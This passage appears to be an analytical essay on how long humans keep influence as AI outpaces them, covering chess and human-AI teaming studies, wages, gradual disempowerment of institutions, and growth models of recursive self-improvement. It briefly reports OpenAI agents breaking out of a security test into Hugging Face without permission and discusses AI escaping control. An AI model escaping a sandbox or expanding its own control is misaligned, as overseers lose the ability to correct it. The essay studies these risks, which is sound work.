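People can also use AI themselves. If a person and a machine do better together than the machine alone, the person still has something to contribute even after the machine wins every direct contest between them, and others have a reason to keep the person involved. Chess players have tried teaming up with computers for almost thirty years.

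Kasparov introduced the idea in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov, in which both players could consult a computer. At first, teams of a person and a computer were stronger than any computer alone. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reprints Kasparov's account of a 2005 tournament open to people, computers and any combination of the two. A strong player with a relatively weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. They beat grandmasters with better machines because they were better at directing their computers' analysis.

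In 2017, a computer playing alone won a major tournament of this kind, and the best team of a person and a computer came third. Twelve years earlier, such teams had beaten the strongest machines.

Correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move and use any engine, gave people their best remaining chance to contribute. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes how he beat the Russian champion in a 2017 game with a move that engines had overlooked because it seemed at first glance to lose a piece. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he maintains that his new ideas in the championship were still "computer checked but human inspired". But he won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

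Nearly all games at this level now end in a draw. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, players drew 26% of the games in the first world championship final, which began in 1950, and 93% in the 30th, which ended in 2019. In Edwards's final, players drew 88% of the games, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. Ten people shared the next title.

This is weaker evidence that people have become useless than it seems. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so when both sides have nearly perfect engines, neither a person nor another machine can add much. People might have more to contribute in a task without such a ceiling. Whatever the reason, though, the team's result no longer depends on the person's skill, so the distinction is of little help to someone hoping to remain influential.

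Experiments outside chess show the same change more directly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

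The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when AI was better than people, the combination did worse than AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of experiments in the review tested both cases with the same design. In identifying birds from pictures, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule AI.

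In most of these experiments, people chose from a fixed set of answers, and the AI systems were mostly older than today's chatbots. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although the difference could have been due to chance. This gave some reason to hope that generative AI would make a better partner.

So far it has not done so on average. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse newer experiments, all of which used generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did separate parts of the task. The papers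 differ greatly, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the newer figures agree well with those of 2024.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, so people kept full influence over the result. In the hotel experiment, keeping a person in charge meant four fewer correct answers in every hundred. A hospital or a court may accept that loss of accuracy because the law requires a person to decide or the public expects it, but a trading firm whose rivals have removed their human traders may not. On this evidence, a capability gap gives employers a reason to take decisions away from people, but does not by itself remove their influence.

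The experiments also all involve tasks with measurable results. When a city decides whether to build a park or a car park, no test can establish that AI made the better choice, because a good choice depends partly on what the residents want. AI may predict the consequences better, but people are still just as qualified to say which consequences they want.

### Income

People also influence the world through what they earn and spend. Someone who is worse than AI at everything might still find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in the work that requires them to give up the least other output.

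Suppose that in an hour an AI system on one server can make 100 sales forecasts or 10 translations, while a person can make one forecast or one translation. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to do one translation, it could make ten forecasts, while the person could make only one. If server time is scarce, the server's owner gains by hiring the person to translate. Each translation the person does frees six minutes of server time, enough for ten more forecasts. The person could therefore earn up to the value of ten forecasts an hour, instead of the value of the one they could make alone.

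The same example shows how wages can collapse. The owner will pay no more for a translation than the price of the six minutes of server time it would take. If an hour of server time costs $200, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If cheaper and more plentiful chips bring the price down to $2, that limit falls to 20 cents. The person's comparative advantage has not changed, because the AI still gives up ten forecasts to do a translation and the person gives up one. Comparative advantage determines which job the person does, but the pay depends on how scarce computing power is.

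The economist Pascual Restrepo extends this reasoning to a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero. Almost all growth comes from adding computers, so the economy would shrink very little if people stopped working. Wages in this model need not fall below today's level, since computing power keeps its value as long as it has other good uses. But wages stop rising with the economy, and most of the new income goes to the owners of computers.

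Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues more optimistically in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that however many chips there are, their owners will always have more valuable uses for them than the work people can do, so computing power will stay scarce enough to keep wages high. This is possible, but comparative advantage does not guarantee it. Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level* (2025) that if AI adds billions of workers while land and other resources grow slowly, each worker's labour may become worth less than the food and housing a person needs. Something similar happened to horses. They could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them, and their number in the United States fell by more than 80% between 1915 and 1960.

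Unlike horses, people can also be customers, and they may prefer to buy from other people. Audiences still watch human chess champions, although a phone plays better, and many would probably go on paying for human nurses, teachers and musicians. In the translation example, the 20-cent limit would not apply to a customer who insisted on a human translator. How much such work could pay depends on how much money the customers have. If everyone lived only by selling personal services to one another, their total income would not grow with the AI economy.

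People could share in that growth by owning part of what produces it. A pensioner with shares in a chip manufacturer might become richer as wages fell, and could spend the money on political campaigns or scientific research. So low wages alone would not end people's economic influence, as long as they own enough of what produces the income and governments protect their property.

### Institutions

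Ownership is one of several ways people already govern others who are more able than themselves. Shareholders who could not run an airline can dismiss its chief executive. Voters who know little about monetary policy can replace the government that appoints the central bank's experts. The median head of a large Swedish company, as the conscription records showed, is less able than about a sixth of the population, and many of those abler people presumably work for such companies. In all these cases, the law determines whose instructions count, regardless of ability.

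Luuk expresses this idea in a formula. An agent's effect on the world is

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*,

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the agent has the access and permission to carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. Take an AI with perfect intelligence and knowledge but little control, so that *I* = 1, *K* = 1 and *C* = 0.1. Its effect is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. A person with *I* = 0.2, *K* = 0.5 and full control has an effect of 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.6. The numbers are invented and the formula is only a sketch, but it captures why a prime minister can matter more than a brilliant adviser.

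Having to get permission would also slow a more intelligent AI proportionately more than a less intelligent one. In Luuk's simulations of digital research, the AI was 8.6 times as fast as a researcher of ordinary ability. When some steps required a lengthy approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast. Both waited equally long, but the wait added proportionately more to the AI's total time because the AI wasted less time elsewhere.

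This is a serious objection to the premise that influence falls as the gap grows. If people keep control of permissions, property and votes, AI could become much more capable without gaining any authority. However, the formula treats control as fixed, while a capable system may be able to increase its own. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face did so without permission. Human institutions also rely on everyone involved having roughly human abilities. An airline's shareholders can replace the chief executive and find an auditor who understands the accounts. But if only AI can understand what an AI system has done, the owners must trust a second AI to check the first.

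*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people may keep every formal right and still lose what makes those rights effective. It notes that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. When people refuse to cooperate, these systems suffer, so those in charge have a reason to listen.

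AI could gradually remove that reason. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and competitors that don't follow lose business. The government comes to depend more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from wages, and uses AI to run its offices and police its streets. A general strike would then stop very little, and a ruler who ordered an attack on protesters would not have to worry about soldiers refusing. These changes reinforce one another, because richer companies can obtain more favourable laws, which help them replace more people. Elections might continue throughout but make less and less difference.

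Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying. In most accounts of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, a very capable AI escapes human control. A loss of influence that involves no disobedience is also hard to stop, because each decision to replace people with AI can seem reasonable to the person making it, and the combined effect becomes clear only later.

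Oil states provide a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less. A government that can fund itself by selling oil depends less on its people's taxes and cooperation, and many oil states are autocratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. It put much of the revenue into a public fund that now owns shares in thousands of companies. Norway's case suggests that institutions can survive a fall in the state's need for its people's labour if they are strong before the oil revenue begins. However, Norway still needed Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army, and no country has yet tried to remain a democracy without needing its people for any of these.

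Many pensioners and people with severe disabilities keep their votes and incomes although the economy does not need their work. These cases would count against Kulveit and colleagues' argument if it assumed that usefulness was people's only protection. But such people live among workers, officials and soldiers who are their relatives or expect to grow old themselves, and who would resist attempts to take away their rights. If machines did all the work of government, everyone's rights would depend on whether the machines followed the law and on who could change their instructions.

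The argument does not prove that human control must end when people are no longer needed. AI systems that reliably obeyed courts and elected governments could enforce human rights as faithfully as human officials do, perhaps more so. But if the systems disobeyed, people would have lost their means of correcting them. Strikes and mutinies can work even when the law has failed, but they require people in essential jobs.

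On this account, people lose their influence over institutions when companies and governments can manage without them. For that to happen, AI must be good at many kinds of work and organisations must adopt it. A tax office that needs five years to replace its computer system will not hand its work to AI as soon as a better model appears. But if each new model makes the next replacement easier, later replacements could happen much faster than early ones.

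## How self-improvement lengthens or shortens the time left to act

Whatever gap in ability would end human influence, the time people have left depends on how soon AI opens it. One equation covers the main possibilities. Let *A* be AI's capability at AI research, on a scale where the best people score 1, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*q*.

The left side is the speed at which AI improves. At parity, where *A* = 1, this speed is *k*. The growth exponent *q* determines how the speed changes as AI improves. Each time *A* doubles, AI improves 1.4 times as fast if *q* is 0.5, twice as fast if *q* is 1, and four times as fast if *q* is 2.

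At this speed, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/(*kA*^*q*). Adding up these times from parity until AI is *G* times as capable as the best people means integrating from 1 to *G*, which gives

time = (*G*^(1−*q*) − 1)/(*k*(1 − *q*)),

or (ln *G*)/*k* if *q* is exactly 1. With *k* = 1 per year, the times in years are:

| *q* | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
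| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If people lose control at a hundredfold gap, the middle column gives *L* in the formula for the latest moment to begin. If they lose control at a tenfold gap instead, the time left falls from 18 years to 4 when *q* is 0.5, but by only about a month when *q* is 2.

People might also get little warning. With *q* = 2, AI is only twice as capable as the best people after six months, but it is ten times as capable after about eleven months and a hundred times as capable a month later. If *q* were 1, AI would take 2.3 years to become ten times as capable, and people would have another 2.3 years to respond before it became a hundred times as capable.

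The table keeps people's ability fixed at 1, but AI tools may raise it. Suppose the ability of people with AI tools grows as the square root of *A*, so that when AI is 100 times as capable as at parity, they are 10 times as capable. AI must then reach 10,000 to be 100 times as capable as they are. If *q* is 1, the time this takes doubles, from 4.6 years to 9.2. If *q* is 1.5, it rises only from 1.8 years to 2.0, and if *q* is 2, it rises by less than four days. Better tools for people therefore add a lot of time in a slow takeoff and almost none in a fast one. If people with AI tools improved as fast as AI did, no gap would open, but the experiments on joint work suggest that the AI would soon produce most of their results.

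The equation also assumes that *A* can be measured, and the value of *q* depends on the scale used. For example, the progress of chess programs has a *q* of 0 when measured in rating points and 1 when measured in playing strength. Ord shows that this choice does not affect whether a curve reaches infinity on a finite date, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time.

### Researchers against harder ideas

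Economists derive *q* from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. If *L* researchers start from a level of technology *A*, they improve it at the speed

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, measures the return to having more researchers at the same time. They duplicate some of one another's work, so if *λ* is 0.5, doubling their number raises output by only 41%. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so the growth rate of *A* falls if the number of researchers stays the same. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers has too.

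AI changes the model because research can now produce researchers. Let *A* stand for how efficiently AI uses computing power. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The researchers contribute a factor of *A*^*λ* and the existing technology a factor of *A*^(1−*β*). Multiplying the two gives

*q* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth therefore keeps accelerating if *λ* is larger than *β*. Ord points out that this version describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards this version as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

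The symbol *r* has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent *q*. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is *λ*/*β* in Jones's model. Both quantities have the same threshold, because *q*, which equals 1 + *λ* − *β*, and *λ*/*β* each exceed 1 exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*. Away from the threshold, they can differ. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, *q* is 1.1 and *λ*/*β* is 1.2. If *λ* is 0.12 and *β* is 0.1, *λ*/*β* is still 1.2 but *q* is only 1.02, so AI accelerates more slowly than in the first case.

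Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with AIs that each write one research paper a month. One AI takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency, and the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it takes 18, two AIs need 3 months and then four AIs need 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an infinite series of doublings following this pattern would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

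If *q* is below 1, progress slows down, but it can still be so fast that people have little time to act. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software's first doubling takes a month and *λ*/*β* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If there is no duplication (*λ* = 1), *q* is 0.57, and AI opens a hundredfold gap in about 18 months. The table gives 18 years for a similar exponent because it assumes a starting speed *k* of 1, whereas a first doubling in one month requires a *k* of nearly 10.

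### Growth that is explosive but never infinite

If the exponent *q* is fixed above 1, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date. With *k* = 1, this takes two years if *q* is 1.5 and one year if *q* is 2. Few if any researchers believe that AI's capability would become infinite.

Ord describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. One example is d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*, in which the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. This could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and sharing ideas makes each researcher's productivity rise in proportion to the logarithm of *A*.

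The distinction matters less for human influence than it does in mathematics. If *A* grows by *A*(1 + ln *A*) a year, which matches the table's speed at parity, AI opens a hundredfold gap after ln(1 + ln 100) years, or 1.7 years. That is slightly sooner than with *q* = 1.5, even though this curve never becomes vertical and the *q* = 1.5 curve does so after two years.

The two kinds of growth are also hard to tell apart while they are happening. Ord imagines a measure of capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would pass a hundred times its starting level in the eleventh month but would stay finite forever. A forecaster who knew only the equation with a fixed exponent would conclude from the same three months that the curve was heading for infinity.

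### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately began to build a slightly better successor. But a developer has to design, train and test each system before it can do any research. In Ord's examples, one round of improvement takes anywhere from seconds, for redesigning the software that lets a model use tools, to decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips.

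If every round takes the same time, *A* can't become infinite on any date. Only a finite number of rounds fit into a finite time, and each adds a finite amount. The delay also lengthens the window. Suppose *q* is 2 and *k* is 1, as before, but AI's capability stays the same during each round and then jumps by as much as it would have gained at that round's starting speed. The time to a hundredfold gap becomes:

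| Generation time | Time to a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 12 months |
| 1 month | 16 months |
| 3 months | 21 months |
| 6 months | 30 months |
| 1 year | 48 months |

The extra time comes with larger jumps in capability. With three-month rounds, AI goes from 19 to 111 times human capability in the last round. People would have more months to prepare, but they could not learn from the failures of a system with 50 times human capability, because nobody would build one.

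The generation time may itself shrink. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described how this could happen in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

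by which time the computers would be infinitely fast. Ord's general result is that *A* becomes infinite on a finite date only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements do not. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. By contrast, the improvement per round can stay the same or even fall slowly. The shortening of the rounds is what makes the curve vertical.

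Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth, but its effect on the time people have to act depends on how long that minimum is. In Solomonoff's example, AI researchers become more than a hundred times as fast after seven doublings, which take 3.97 years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the seven take 4.5 years, which gives people about six months more. If no doubling can take less than a year, they take eight years. A minimum protects people only if it is long compared with the time they need to respond.

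With such a floor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, now at a machine's pace. Finally, capability levels off as AI approaches some limit, such as the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Ord adds that AI progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace stayed there, each year would bring a decade's progress.

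### Training runs

In software, the longest part of producing a new generation of AI is usually the training run, which takes about three months. Developers can shorten it by using part of any efficiency gain for speed. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer with a thirtyfold gain could train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing power. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, all the runs together take 20 months, or eight months if each takes 75% as long.

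*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch*, a 2025 research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much retraining slows progress. Its central assumption is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training time must also halve, which takes one more doubling, for a total of about six. In the growth equation, this lowers *q* from 1.2 to 1.17 and, with *k* = 1, lengthens the time to a hundredfold gap from 3.0 years to 3.2. In an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining lowers *q* from 2 to 1.5 and lengthens that time much more, from 1 year to 1.8.

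The note also simulates an explosion that begins when training still takes 100 days. In one typical case, software becomes infinitely good in about five months without retraining and about sixteen months with it. Retraining adds a longer delay here because developers have had no chance to shorten their training runs beforehand. If they automate research gradually and speed up training along the way, much of this delay will be gone by the time AI surpasses people. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, also need no new training run. If those improvements are powerful enough, an explosion could be faster than in the simulations.

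### Software, chips and factories

AI could also improve the machines it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. It measures each loop's potential in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power.

| Loop | Work AI would have to take over | Main delay | Room for improvement |
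|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a model: about 3 months | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Adapting factories and making new chips: many months | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Building factories: years | About 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

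Forethought stresses that the figures for room for improvement are very rough. The order of the delays is much more certain. AI companies will probably automate software work before anyone automates a chip factory, because software work is entirely digital and the companies can train AI on their own employees' work.

The slowest loop is also the most likely to keep accelerating. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they build new ones. If they also improve their own design, growth becomes faster than exponential, unless they run short of raw materials. Software has no such built-in doubling, so its progress can keep accelerating only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Forethought puts the probability that progress would accelerate at about 50% through software alone, 75% if chip technology is added and 90% with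 all three loops, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

If software progress stalls, that may only postpone the danger. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. People would then have a second period to act before the hardware loops sped up, though much more capable AI would already exist. In a more dangerous scenario, the software explosion goes far enough to shorten the delays in chip-making too, and there is no pause.

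The slower loops also need the cooperation of more people. An American company with enough chips could carry out a software explosion inside its own data centres. To improve the chips, it would need firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. To expand production, it would also need mines, power stations and building permits. A government or company could refuse to provide any of these, at least until AI can manage without its cooperation.

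Revenue connects the feedback loops before robots do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that better AI earns its developer more money to buy chips and data, which make AI better still. Individual companies are already doing this. A loop through the whole economy would be slower, because customers have to adopt AI before they pay for it.

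### Where the loop can jam

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop as a chain of links and measure each link's strength by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.5%. The loop's strength is the product, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect how easily researchers find new ones, which adds a direct effect of, say, 0.5. The total is 0.9, which has the same role as *q*. Since it is below 1, progress slows. If the link from capability to research rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would be 1.06 and progress would keep accelerating on its own.

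Because the links multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. Experiments are an obvious candidate. AI researchers can propose any number of new algorithms, but they need chips to find out which ones work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model research as a combination of thinking and experiments, with a share *α* for thinking. If the stock of chips for experiments is fixed, extra AI researchers add only to the thinking, and the exponent becomes

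*q* = 1 + *αλ* − *β*.

With *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, if thinking alone mattered (*α* = 1), *q* would be 1.3 and AI would open a hundredfold gap in 2.5 years at *k* = 1. If thinking and experiments mattered equally (*α* = 0.5), *q* would be 0.9 and the same gap would take 5.8 years. The shortage of chips for experiments would turn an explosion into a slowdown and more than double the time left.

Even this formula may overstate what AI can do, because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If testing each new idea took a fixed amount of computing power, adding more AI researchers would eventually achieve nothing. Eth and Davidson reply that the amount is not fixed. Better algorithms make the same experiment need less computing power, and researchers can learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from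 models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also remove bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

The reply is convincing for experiments that remain useful at the same size. It is weaker if the important questions concern the newest and largest models, because the experiments would then grow with the models. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that past progress may have depended on a growing supply of chips, which kept letting researchers work at new scales where some discoveries were easy. Those discoveries would run out if the supply stopped growing. The effects of more researchers and more chips are hard to separate in the historical record because both grew together.

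AI may also run out of the parts of the job it is good at. Suppose that a model spends half its computing power on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other parts. A spurt would be easy to mistake for the start of an explosion, and it could still matter if AI passed the point of no return before the spurt ended.

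A lack of better training data could also slow the loop. Developers now improve training data with help from human experts, but those experts can't supply examples that surpass the best human work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would have to make such data itself, which would slow an explosion without stopping it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, already produces some superhuman examples, and it works best where a computer can check the answers.

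This unevenness affects which gap the equation describes, since AI could get better at improving algorithms at an accelerating rate while hardly getting better at negotiation or management. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow and broad capabilities and note that only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. If broad capability rose only as the square root of *A*, a hundredfold gap in it would again require *A* to reach 10,000. With *q* = 1 that would double the time left, but with *q* = 2 it would add almost nothing. People would be safe from a fast explosion in narrow capability only if very little of it carried over to other work.

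### Cheaper AI labour and AI that can do more

Jones's model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. An AI that writes better code with the same computing power is more efficient, but it becomes more capable only when it can do a task that previously required a person.

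Suppose that AI labour becomes almost free but AI can do only 90% of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining 10%. If no task can make up for another, total research rises at most tenfold, however many AI researchers there are. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. The limit is much higher if tasks can partly replace one another. With the paper's baseline degree of substitution, people and AI could produce about 370 times as much research even if AI can do only 90% of the tasks.

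Now suppose that AI learns more tasks but does not become more efficient. The same chips have to cover more work, so each task gets less computing power. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more could produce at most ten times as much research as its people produce alone, even if AI learned every task. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so without further growth in the research force, progress would slow.

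A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the slower one sets the pace. Let *η* be the percentage by which efficiency rises when technology improves by 1%, and *μ* the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks falls. Let *σ* measure how easily tasks replace one another, from 0 for not at all towards 1. The conditions are

*λη* > *β* and *λμ* > (1 − *σ*)*β*.

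If *η* is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar one that *λ* must exceed *β*. AI meets it if *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.4. But if *μ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.5, AI fails the capability condition, because 0.15 falls short of the required 0.2. Research would speed up at first and then slow down as the human-only tasks held it back.

In this model, an explosion can happen even though AI never does every task, as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. So people cannot assume they are safe just because some part of AI research still needs them. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if AI met both conditions.

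While some essential tasks still require people, though, those people can slow the loop by refusing to work, as strikers can in an economy that needs their labour. Only the few remaining researchers at the leading AI companies would have this power, and they would lose it as AI learned their last tasks.

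## How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The growth equation describes either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on its exponent, so it alone cannot show that AI would soon be far ahead of people. The evidence has to come from companies where AI already does part of the research. Most measurements by these companies and outside researchers in 2026 indicate that AI progress has sped up and that AI's own work is an important reason.

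A faster pace is different from a pace that keeps rising by itself. If AI progress becomes twice as fast and stays there, ten years' worth of progress at the old pace takes five years. If it becomes twice as fast and every further year's worth of progress raises the pace by another 50%, the same ten years' worth takes less than a year and a half. If this continues with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips, the acceleration is self-sustaining, and the timing argument is much stronger.

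### What the companies report

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in June 2026. In May, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 employees in research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

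Anthropic published these figures while preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for an industry-wide pause (Fortune, 2026), and large numbers would help with both. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it, although they thought it had made them faster. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

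Tests with a fixed goal are more reliable than polls. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, AI improves most quickly on this kind of task, because a computer can score every attempt.

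Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement using 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred Claude's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

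OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March, measuring length by how long a person would take. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If people still took as long as before to do the other 54%, automation would make this work less than twice as fast.

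In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

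Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI, so AI could account for much of the recent gain while the overall pace stayed the same. But the October finding is better evidence about the pace than a remark in an interview, because it came with measurements. It also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its research noticeably faster.

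### The length of tasks AI can do

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, does not depend on company data. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure as about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The rate has therefore risen from about 1.7 doublings a year to about 3.3.

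In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. METR made the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy, so the oldest and newest figures are harder to compare.

Time horizons are good evidence that AI is improving faster at software work, but they cannot show why. Developers have also bought more chips and put much more effort into reinforcement learning, and either could shorten the doubling time even if AI did no research. Researchers need data from inside an AI company to separate these causes.

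### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

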